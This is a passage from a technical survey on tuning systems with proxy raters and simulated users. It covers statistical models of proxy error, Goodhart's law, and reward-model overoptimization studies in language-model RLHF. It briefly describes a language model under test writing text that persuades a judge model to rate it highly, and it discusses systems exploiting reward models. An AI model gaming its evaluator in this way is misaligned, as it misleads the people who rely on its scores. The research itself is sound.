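A drawing might have three correct sides of length 1, a fourth of length 0.5, and right angles throughout. The gap is 0.5 and the total length is 3.5, so the gap score is 0.86. The average length is 0.875, so the three long sides score 0.875 each, the short one scores 0.57, and their product is 0.38. The angles score 1, which makes the overall score 0.86 × 0.38 × 1 = 0.33. A closed diamond with four equal sides and turns of 60, 120 and 60 degrees scores 0.75³ = 0.42, so the script ranks the diamond higher. Some people would probably consider the unfinished square closer to the goal.

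The script also operated the program's controls, following a fixed routine:

1. It requested random grids until a drawing scored above 0.25.
2. It selected the best drawing and up to two others within 10% of its score, then asked for a new grid.
3. If the new grid contained no improvement, it asked for an alternative.
4. After three failed attempts it went back to an earlier grid and tried again from there.

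Hornby and Bongard tested three versions of the program on two target shapes (a square and a triangle) and three grid sizes. They ran each combination 250 times, for a total of 4,500 runs, far more than they could have done with people. For squares on the largest grid, the basic program and the better TAU variant, which compares drawings, performed as follows:

| Score required | Basic: successful runs | Basic: average rounds | TAU: successful runs | TAU: average rounds |
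|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of perfect | 89.6% | 32 | 96.8% | 16 |
| 95% | 44.0% | 63 | 96.4% | 23 |
| 99% | 2.8% | 69 | 83.6% | 25 |

Hornby and Bongard describe TAU as up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable. The reliability figure depends heavily on how close to perfect the square has to be. With a threshold of 99%, both TAU variants succeeded more than 15 times as often as the basic program. At 80%, the variant in the table succeeded only slightly more often, and the score-predicting variant slightly less often (87.6%). A designer who is happy with a good rough shape would need fewer rounds but see hardly any difference in reliability.

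The averages include only successful runs, so at 99% the basic program's average comes from just seven of 250 runs.

The test may also have been too easy for TAU. TAU's internal model receives the ratio of each line's length to the average and the angles between the lines. The script computes two of its three scores from these same quantities, and the relative size of the gap also follows from them. Although Hornby and Bongard stress that the model and the script use different features, the model therefore had everything that determined the script's answers in a convenient form, which comes close to the inverse crime described earlier.

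### When the script makes mistakes

The square-drawing script never misjudged a drawing. *A Framework for Search and Application Agnostic Interactive Optimization* (Powers, Pell and Bongard, 2020) examined how errors affect another system, which lets ordinary search algorithms work from human comparisons. The system asks a rater whether each new candidate solution is better than certain earlier ones, and uses the answers to sort the candidate into a tree. The search algorithm receives a number based on the candidate's position in the tree.

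Powers and colleagues tested 13 search methods on 24 mathematical functions, running each of the 312 pairings 120 times. A scripted rater answered comparisons by calculating the function's value and, in some versions, reversed a fixed share of its answers at random. With a perfect rater, most methods did at least as well as when they received the function's value directly. When the rater was 95% accurate, 34% of the pairings did significantly worse and only two did significantly better.

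Each candidate needs many comparisons, which helps to explain why so few errors had such a large effect. Each run had 5,000 candidates. If the tree is well balanced, a candidate late in the run faces about 12 comparisons, and a 95% accurate rater has a 0.95¹² = 54% chance of answering all of them correctly. Nearly half of these candidates would therefore be misplaced, though often not far from the right position. A whole run would also take roughly 50,000 comparisons, too many for one person to supply.

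Powers and colleagues also checked whether the methods kept their ranks. They report that with the perfect rater, the ranks matched those from direct access to the function in about 87% of cases, but a figure caption gives 77%. The percentage counts exact matches in rank, but they interpret it as the chance that a better method stays better. Matches became rarer as the rater's accuracy fell.

They left tests with people to future work and acknowledged that people probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Still, their results are a reason for caution about TAU's success with an error-free user. TAU is a different program and might tolerate errors better, but Hornby and Bongard did not test this.

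### An optimizer trained on simulated typists

Liao, Belo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization with Model-Informed Priors*, went further and tested their system with people. Their method, HOMI, trains an interface optimizer on simulated users before any real user tries it. They applied it to a virtual-reality keyboard that floats in front of the user. The optimizer chooses the width and height of the keys, between 20 and 40 millimetres. The user types a sentence or two, and the software calculates a score that is 70% speed and 30% accuracy. The optimizer then proposes another size. Because the score measures performance, the simulated users have to imitate people's typing rather than their preferences.

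Bayesian optimization is a common method for such problems. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses a fixed rule to choose the next design, balancing sizes that look promising against sizes whose scores are still uncertain. Liao and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to find good designs for simulated typists. The finished product includes this network.

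Each simulated typist follows two formulas from research on pointing and touch. The time to reach a key is

a + b × log₂(D/W + 1),

where D is the distance to the key and W is its width or height, whichever is smaller. The second formula describes how widely the touches scatter around the key's centre. Liao and colleagues estimated the formulas' six parameters from five people who typed 20 sentences each, and then generated new typists by drawing parameters at random from around those people's averages.

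Twelve other people then tried HOMI's optimizer and two competitors, TAF and ConBO, for ten rounds each. TAF reuses statistical models of the five earlier people, while ConBO learns from each participant in turn. All three methods improved people's scores, with no significant difference between them overall. HOMI was better than TAF in rounds two and three and better than ConBO in round three, but all three performed similarly from about round six. The workload that participants reported did not differ significantly either.

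Even the early advantage calls for some caution, because Liao and colleagues tested each of the ten rounds separately. With a strict correction for ten tests, the difference between methods would remain significant in round three (p = 0.002) but not in round two (p = 0.040). In a simulated typing test on a touchscreen keyboard, TAF had barely improved, but in the test with real people it caught up with HOMI. The simulation therefore exaggerated HOMI's lead, or at least how long it would last.

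The benefit was clearest for the first people to use the system. The first three participants averaged 0.54 with HOMI but 0.37 with ConBO, and some complained that ConBO's keys were strange or tiny. The two methods had similar scores for later participants, because ConBO had by then learned from real people. Each group had three people, but the pattern makes sense because simulated users are most useful before any human data exist.

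The evidence that HOMI outperforms standard Bayesian optimization comes only from simulated users. Liao and colleagues left standard Bayesian optimization and manual adjustment out of the study with real users to keep it under an hour, and relied on earlier research about how the two perform. Their introduction nevertheless says that HOMI outperformed both in that study.

A comparison with a simple fixed keyboard would also have been useful. In the time formula, doubling the size of square keys doubles both D and W, so the typing time does not change. The scatter of touches grows more slowly than the keys, so larger keys also mean fewer misses. As printed, the formulas make the largest square keys best for every simulated typist, although Liao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which larger keys slow people down. HOMI may therefore start well more because its first guess is sensible than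 because it adapts to individuals.

Unlike DeepDrummer's tuning, HOMI continuously checks whether the real user resembles the simulated ones. A separate network predicts the range of scores that simulated typists would get on each keyboard. The software converts the difference between a person's actual score and this prediction into a p-value, which is low when the score is surprising. If the running average of these p-values, p̄, falls below a threshold τ, the standard rule for choosing designs gets a weight of (τ − p̄)/τ. In the simulated tests τ was 0.1, so an average of 0.06 would give the standard rule 40% of the weight. The check takes effect only from round four, so it did not contribute to HOMI's early lead.

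In the user study, the standard rule had a weight of about 0.3 to 0.5 even for the participants whom Liao and colleagues call well modelled, and 0.7 to 1 for the least typical. For a person who typed like the simulated population, p̄ would be around 0.5 and the weight would be zero. So either real people differed from the simulated typists or the predicted ranges were too narrow. In the simulated tests, a version without this mechanism stopped improving with unfamiliar typists, while the full version kept improving.

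### What a good result says about the proxy

Suppose the wallpaper developer tunes the program on a proxy and Ines likes the result. How strongly this supports the proxy depends on how many of the 50 settings she would have liked. If she would have liked 40 of them, a worthless proxy that picks at random succeeds 80% of the time, and a good proxy that succeeds 95% of the time is only about 1.2 times as likely to please her. If she would have liked only five, the worthless proxy succeeds 10% of the time, and the good proxy is 9.5 times as likely to please her.

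DeepDrummer may be fairly insensitive to its settings. Alain and colleagues found that even the two slower ways of feeding sound to the critic appeared to work. If most reasonable settings work, the study with 25 people is good evidence for DeepDrummer but weak evidence for the proxy that helped to tune it.

A single successful case can show that the method is practical. Alain and colleagues ran all of DeepDrummer, an interactive program, on a network's answers, and the resulting settings worked for people they had not consulted during tuning. To show that the proxy caused the improvement, they would have needed a second version of DeepDrummer with settings chosen another way. Each listener would have had to train both versions, giving another 80 ratings before the blind comparison.

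## Analysis: when a choice made on a proxy holds for people

A developer who tunes a system on a proxy, as Alain and colleagues did, sees one setting score higher than another and has to guess how much of the lead will remain when people give the ratings. A simple model of the score gives an estimate if its assumptions hold.

### The parts of a proxy score

Suppose the wallpaper developer scores each setting by the percentage of its final patterns that the proxy rates "like". In run r, setting k scores

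P_kr = H_k + c + T_k + N_kr.

H_k is the human score, the average that setting k would reach if people gave all the ratings. The constant c is an error that the proxy makes equally for every setting, such as rating everything too high. T_k is the proxy-specific taste, an error that differs between settings. If the proxy overrates stripes, T_k is high for settings that lead to stripes. N_kr is the run noise, the part of the score due to chance in run r.

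When the developer subtracts setting B's score from setting A's, c cancels:

P_A − P_B = (H_A − H_B) + (T_A − T_B) + (N_A − N_B).

If a proxy scores every setting 20 points too high, the error does not affect comparisons between settings. Averaging n runs of each setting divides the variance of the noise by n. The taste term is the same in every run, so averaging more runs does not reduce it.

Some shared errors cancel only partly. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, considers a language model that judges outputs as good or bad and correctly identifies 90% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones. If these rates are the same for the old and new versions of a product, the measured difference is 85% of the real one and has the same sign. But if the new version raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%, and the judge recognizes only 87% of the new version's good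 outputs, the real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. A larger test would estimate this apparent loss more precisely without correcting the error.

The design of a test can determine whether a proxy's errors cancel out. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured two biases in language-model judges. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of those of the stronger MiniMax models. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise, which repeated runs can average out. Meaningless padding also swayed the judges, though it affected the stronger models less. Randomizing the order does not remove this second bias, because a setting that produces longer answers benefits in every run.

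Comparisons of finished systems show how much error can remain after noise is removed. Wei and Jia examined 1,324 pairs of translation systems in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021). BERTScore is a neural measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, and its choice of the better system differed from that of human raters in 10.2% of cases. Bias accounted for 8.6 of those percentage points and the metric's variance for 1.3. Human ratings were unbiased by definition, because their average was the standard, but they varied a lot. As a result, some metrics picked the better system more reliably than a small sample of human judgements did.

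Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found much larger differences between recent language models. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The answers came from nine systems, which form 36 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on which system was better in 34 of the 36 pairs. GPT-6 Luna agreed in only 21, and guessing would agree in 18 on average.

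Han and Kim then checked how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the voters' choice reliably, using 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, often fewer than the voters needed. Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight. Some of these failures may be near-ties that a larger sample would settle. Luna also favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, which is a taste term in the formula. Because the test measures agreement with the taste of Arena voters, Haiku's success does not make its verdicts more correct than those of Opus, but a rater proxy should be judged by how closely it matches the intended users.

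### How much of a lead survives

To turn a proxy lead into an expected human lead, assume that H, T and N are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with standard deviations σ_H, σ_T and σ_N across settings or runs. Call the human lead of A over B L, and the proxy lead D. Then

- the variance of L is 2σ_H²
- the variance of D is 2(σ_H² + σ_T² + σ_N²/n)
- the covariance of L and D is 2σ_H², because L is the only part that they share.

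For normal variables, the expected value of L at a given D is D times the covariance divided by the variance of D. The factors of 2 cancel, which leaves

expected human lead = proxy lead × σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_T² + σ_N²/n).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same kind of fraction for the score of a single output. The expected human lead is smaller than the proxy lead because part of a large proxy lead usually comes from the proxy's errors.

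Suppose that each standard deviation is 3 points and that A leads by 6 points on the proxy. After one run of each setting the fraction is 9 / (9 + 9 + 9), or one third, so the expected human lead is 2 points. After very many runs it is 9 / (9 + 9), or one half, and the expected lead is 3 points. The same assumptions give the probability that A is really better:

| Runs per setting | Expected human lead | Probability that A is better |
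|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 72% |
| 5 | 2.7 points | 81% |
| Very many | 3.0 points | 84% |

The developer in the first section had 50 settings and ran each five times. With these standard deviations, the winner's proxy score would be about 10 points above the average setting's, and its human score about 4.5 points above. A perfect, noiseless rater would find a setting 6.7 points above the average. Unlimited repeats on the proxy would raise the gain in human score only from 4.5 to 4.8 points. Using the same 250 runs to test 125 settings twice each would raise it to 4.9, if the extra settings were as good on average as the first 50, even though luck would account for more of the winner's proxy score.

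The gap between the promised 10 points and the expected 4.5 illustrates the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that the estimate for the highest-scoring option is too optimistic, though picking that option is not a bad decision. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to "The Optimizer's Curse" gives figures for a choice among three options. If all three are equally good, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. The original paper had put the excess at 0.22 instead of 0.54.

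The setting with the highest score is the best choice only if all the scores are equally reliable. Suppose one setting scores 6 points above the average after a single run, and another scores 5 points above it after 20 runs. The formula predicts an advantage with human raters of 2 points for the first and 2.4 for the second, so the developer should choose the second. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes how an aggressive search on noisy scores can select a setting that does worse on new data.

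The fraction also depends on which settings the developer compares. Among settings that people find almost equally good, σ_H might be 1 point instead of 3. If the proxy's systematic error still varies by 3 points across those settings, a 6-point lead in proxy scores predicts a human lead of only 0.6 points, even after unlimited runs. A proxy that easily separates good programs from terrible ones can therefore be almost useless for final adjustments.

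Repeated runs on the proxy are enough to estimate σ_N, but separating σ_H from σ_T requires human scores for several settings. Schultzberg estimates the equivalent quantities from past product changes that a company tested both with a judge and on real users. One example uses 183 experiments in which a news site showed readers two headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Its ratings contained little noise, yet differences in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks between headlines. A precise proxy helps little when it measures something other than the outcome of interest, in this case clarity instead of clicks.

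Mixing different kinds of changes in such a record can also make a proxy look better than it is. Schultzberg constructs two groups of changes where the judge has no predictive value within either group, but the squared correlation across both is 0.81 because one group has higher scores on both measures. A developer choosing learning rates should therefore estimate the fraction from comparisons of learning rates rather than of whole products.

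The agreement rate on individual items is easier to measure, and under the same normal assumptions it determines the fraction. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived the relationship in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. For example, a proxy that picks the better of two items 75% of the time has a fraction of one half. But when they optimized against reward models, models with similar accuracy led to quite different results, and some were far from the predicted curve. They suspected that errors not covered by the normal assumptions were responsible.

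### Four ways a proxy misleads

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimizes it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

The formula describes the regressional kind. Choosing a high score also selects for favourable errors, so the winning wallpaper setting disappoints Ines a little. This happens with every imperfect proxy, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, since a developer can correct for it with probability theory. If it were the only kind, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected human score. Gao and colleagues saw the true score eventually fall as the proxy score rose, so the regressional kind alone can't explain their results.

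Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leads to items unlike any the proxy learned from. Suppose Ines preferred the more detailed of her 80 patterns, and the proxy learned to score detail highly. A setting that fills every centimetre with tiny shapes would then get an excellent score, although she would find the result unbearable. In their example for language models, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop improving beyond some length. The formula doesn't account for this because it applies the same fraction to every lead, however extreme.

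Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality without causing it. Perhaps one careful designer made all the symmetrical patterns in Ines's file and also preferred muted colours. Ines likes the symmetry, but the proxy has learned to reward the colours. The proxy predicts her ratings well within the file, but a setting that steers the program towards muted colours raises the proxy score without making her like the patterns more. A fraction estimated from the file would therefore be too high, while one estimated by testing such settings with people would account for the error. For this reason, Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data.

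The adversarial kind requires a person or system with a different goal. If a wallpaper shop chooses its supplier with a publicly available proxy, a supplier can adjust its program to exploit that proxy's weaknesses. A language model under test might also write text that persuades another language model to give it a high rating. The formula assumes that errors are independent of quality, so it does not account for deliberate exploitation. Gao and colleagues considered their GPT-3-family models too weak for such strategies, but warned that more capable systems might break the patterns they had found.

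Even without an adversary, the normal distribution may describe the errors poorly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If one of the 50 wallpaper settings produces a texture that is no better than average but that the proxy overrates by 30 points, that setting will almost certainly win. The formula would predict a human advantage of about 14 points, but the search would have gained nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, further optimization does harm, as it would if people hated the texture.

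### What each claim assumes

A proxy that cannot choose between two settings may still be good enough for a more modest purpose. The following claims run roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Claim | What the proxy has to get right | Harmless errors |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | The format of the answers | Any taste at all |
| The program can learn some consistent taste | Answers that follow a rule the program could discover | The wrong favourites |
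| It needs about 80 ratings | How complicated people's taste is, and how often they make mistakes or change their minds | The wrong favourites, if they are equally hard to learn |
| Method A beats method B | The sign of the difference between A and B | Equal generosity to both |
| People will be satisfied | The human score itself | Only small ones |

An unrealistic rater can test the first claim better than a realistic one. A script that dislikes all 80 patterns will expose a crash that happens when the program has no "likes" to learn from, while a lifelike proxy might never trigger it. Hornby and Bongard established the second claim for TAU with a square-drawing script, though the test may have been too easy.

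The third and fourth claims are not strictly ordered. A proxy that never makes mistakes will underestimate how many ratings both methods need, but it may still rank the methods correctly. The comparison comes later in the table because it can fail even if the proxy has a realistic error rate and realistically complicated preferences. For example, a modest preference for stripes is enough to make the comparison fail if method A produces more stripes than method B.

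The last claim depends on the constant c, which cancelled in every comparison. If the proxy labels 60% of the patterns as liked and that figure is 20 points too high, people will like 40%. The best of 50 settings may therefore still not be good enough. Standard validation checks whether a judge agrees with people about single outputs or about the ranking of systems. Schultzberg also points out that such agreement does not establish that a higher score after a change will mean a better result for users. In a worked example with invented but plausible figures, a company that accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change with no benefit needs a measured gain of almost 3 points before it can skip the test on real users.

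### Will any consistent taste do?

One argument for tuning DeepDrummer on a proxy with cruder taste than a person's is that tuning concerns how well the program learns rather than what it learns. If so, it doesn't matter what the proxy prefers as long as its answers are consistent.

A setting chosen with one rater can work equally well for another with different tastes. Suppose the wallpaper program treats red and blue the same way, so that swapping them everywhere changes nothing else. Each setting then gives the same average result for a rater who likes only blue patterns as for one who likes only red, and the developer can use either rater to tune the program for the other. A proxy whose tastes differ from people's can also help the developer rule out very bad settings. If the learning rate is so low that the internal preference model barely changes in 80 ratings, the program will fail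 whatever the rater likes.

It breaks down when people make more mistakes than the proxy. Suppose the program estimates how much Ines likes stripes, on a scale where the average customer is 0 and customers vary around that average with variance s². She gives a striped pattern a numerical rating y, which equals her true liking plus an error with variance v. The program starts at 0 and moves a fraction α of the way towards her rating, so its new estimate is αy. Its expected squared error is

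(1 − α)²s² + α²v,

which is smallest at α = s² / (s² + v).

A perfectly consistent proxy has v = 0, so the best setting in the test is α = 1, which accepts each rating in full. If real customers have v = 4s², the best setting for a single rating is 0.2. With α = 1, the expected squared error would be 4s², four times the error from ignoring the rating. More ratings do not help, because at α = 1 the estimate is simply the latest rating. Over 80 ratings of striped patterns, the best constant setting for these customers is about 0.03, which reduces the error to 0.07s².

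Measured examples are harder to find. Wen and colleagues come close in a study of how to build test sets for reward models, which used one reward model in place of human judgement. With error-free labels and a fixed number of answers, collecting more answers per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. When they simulated annotators who made mistakes and counted every comparison as a cost, this advantage soon faded for one way of optimizing the language model and was insignificant for the other. Because they changed noise and cost together, noise may not be the whole explanation. In AlpacaFarm, too, the disagreement built into the simulated raters affected what the simulation could reproduce.

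A comparison between two versions of a program can also reverse when people's tastes are more complex than the proxy's. Suppose the wallpaper comes in ten colours and eight motifs, giving 80 combinations. One version of the program scores each colour and each motif and adds the two, so it has 18 numbers to learn. Another stores a separate score for each combination. If the proxy rates certain colours highly whatever the motif, the first version can learn to predict its ratings from fewer than 20 well-chosen examples, while the second needs all 80, so the developer picks the first. But Ines likes blue flowers and red stripes and dislikes red flowers and blue stripes. The first version can't get all four right, however many ratings she gives, because no sum of a colour score and a motif score fits them. The second version can, because it learns each combination separately.

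Alain and colleagues do not mention adding errors to their proxy's answers, so their search may have favoured settings that give each rating too much weight. If the best learning rate for listeners was only somewhat lower than the best rate for the proxy, the researchers could easily have missed the difference in their own rating sessions.

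## Closed simulations: a reward model plays the human

Measuring overoptimization requires finding the point at which further optimization starts to make a system worse. This takes trusted scores for a huge number of outputs, and collecting them from people is too expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which a large reward model replaced the human raters and everything else worked as it would with people.

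### Two reward models in different roles

The experiment had five steps:

1. A language model from the GPT-3 family, already trained to follow instructions, wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction.
2. The gold reward model, a network with 6 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), scored both answers and always marked the higher-scoring one as better. It labelled 100,000 pairs.
3. A smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The other 10,000 served to check it.
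4. The researchers optimized the language model to get high scores from the smaller reward model.
5. The gold model scored the resulting answers.

The gold reward model is the rater proxy, and the smaller model is the internal preference model. Gao and colleagues call the smaller model the "proxy" because it approximates the gold model.

They used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score from the internal preference model. The wallpaper program does much the same when it generates many patterns and shows Ines one of the best. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself.

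### How far the system has moved

Both methods can be gentle or aggressive. To measure how far optimization had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original system and the optimized one:

KL = the average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over outputs y of the optimized system,

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and the optimized system produce y. The unit is the nat. If the wallpaper program first draws stripes and flowers equally often and later draws stripes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. It is zero if nothing has changed.

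For best-of-n there is a shortcut. Let u be the share of the original system's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). That last average is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

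The divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. It only roughly triples when n grows more than 60-fold.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper limit. It is accurate when the n outputs rarely include duplicates. If the wallpaper program could draw only one striped and one flowered pattern, with equal probability, the true divergence could never exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats, no matter how large n was. Long answers from a language model rarely repeat word for word, so the formula is usually more accurate for them than for a program with few possible outputs.

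### Where the score peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the original system's average score to zero and measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The numbers α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the internal preference model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it.

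The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β, the distance, as the highest score.) At twice this distance, the gain has fallen back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, so the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold for very small changes.

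With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would give these gold scores:

| n | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Losing all of it would take d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, so a developer using best-of-n is more likely to waste computing power than to ruin the system. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model. It also uses more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the two methods can't be compared by distance alone. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found, with human judges, that both methods gave similar quality at equal reward, although reinforcement learning had moved further.

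Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the curve predicted the gold scores well. They tested the reinforcement-learning curve less strictly, by fitting it to the early part of runs they had already seen.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger internal preference models reached higher gold scores and were harder to exploit. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with model size. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes, while β fell as size increased.

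The amount of data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. The 2,000-comparison threshold applies to networks that have to judge answers to all kinds of instructions. Learning a person's taste can take less data, since DeepDrummer's critic learned something useful from 80 ratings.

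Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, too few to establish a trend. The 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model sooner.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts points as the language model moves away from its starting version. In this experiment, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting version, it raised the internal preference model's score without raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their other settings.

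### Several internal models instead of one

One internal preference model may not share another's weaknesses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement.

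Suppose five models score one wallpaper pattern 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, and all five score a second pattern 0.8. The first pattern has the higher mean, 1 against 0.8, but both cautious rules choose the second. Under the rule that uses the lowest score, the first pattern gets −3 and the second gets 0.8. Under the rule that subtracts half the variance from the mean, the first pattern gets −1, because its variance is 4, and the second still gets 0.8.

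Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the gold labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules showed no overoptimization with or without flipped labels, but the mean overoptimized when labels were flipped. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final score.

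The results in *Helping or Herding?*, also from 2023, were less encouraging. Its reward models learned from human preferences, but larger models still judged the results. On a summarization task, summaries optimized with ensembles of separately pretrained reward models beat the starting system's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from the same pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. But the ensembles kept any error that all their members shared. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. After optimization with an ensemble, about half of the system's answers were lists.

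Coste and colleagues' random label flips have no such pattern, which may be why their ensembles did better. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so the flips cannot fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who tests an ensemble on a gold model with random errors should expect it to protect less well against people's systematic errors.

### Fresh ratings between rounds

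Gao and colleagues collected all the comparisons before optimization began, whereas the wallpaper program gets a new rating for each pattern it proposes. They analysed the interactive case only theoretically. If the system covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd ln k over a single round. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, and going from three to four would add 0.29βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances covered in each round sum to d.

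*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of the experiment. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled new answers from the latest language model, and a new reward model was trained on those labels. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at high KL divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive, even when the reward model was trained only on the newest labels. Fresh ratings therefore helped without a larger training set, although keeping the labels from all rounds worked best.

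Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted from the original language model in every round and kept only the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest language model, which is closer to what the formula assumes, the model did not recover from earlier overoptimization. An interactive program that builds on its own previous designs, as many evolutionary art tools do, could have a similar problem.

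### Larger models in 2026

Recent experiments have used much larger gold models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used one with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score a system reached grew roughly as √(ln M). On this curve, doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises the score about three quarters as much as doubling them from 600 to 1,200, but requires 250 times as many new labels.

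The curve fitted well for all three sizes of internal preference model, even when random errors changed a third of the gold model's labels. For the smallest model, though, plain ln M fitted about equally well. The smooth rise from 600 comparisons also makes a threshold near 2,000 unlikely, so that threshold may be specific to the older models or their training.

Aouad and colleagues derived the same growth from a simplified theory in which gold scores are independent and normally distributed. This result suggests that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a system trained on little data should stay close to where it started.

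A more accurate internal preference model can train a worse system. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of language model as judges of short stories. One wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better story, and the other chose at once. Both learned from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the judges that chose at once trained a better writer, according to the gold model. Within one training run, a reasoning judge with 79.2% agreement was more useful than a later version with 82.3%.

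The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning may not explain the advantage. The advantage also may not extend beyond the gold model. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the writer trained by the quick judges 42 times, which is close to chance.

### A partial check against human ratings

Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences to future work. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, came closer by using texts that several people had already rated. They gave more weight to texts that a proxy scored highly and calculated how much the average human rating rose. They predicted the rise with

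A√KL + B × KL,

which is the best-of-n curve with A = α and B = −β. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and tested the prediction on the rest. When GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores, the average human rating rose by 0.068 at a divergence of 0.10 nats, and the prediction was off by 0.012 on average.

This supports the curve only near its start. Choi and colleagues checked distances up to 0.10 nats, while choosing the better of two answers already gives a distance of about 0.19, and the peak in the invented example above is at 6.25. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any proxy score leads to a curve of this form at small distances, so the good fit is not evidence that human ratings fall at larger distances as the formula predicts.

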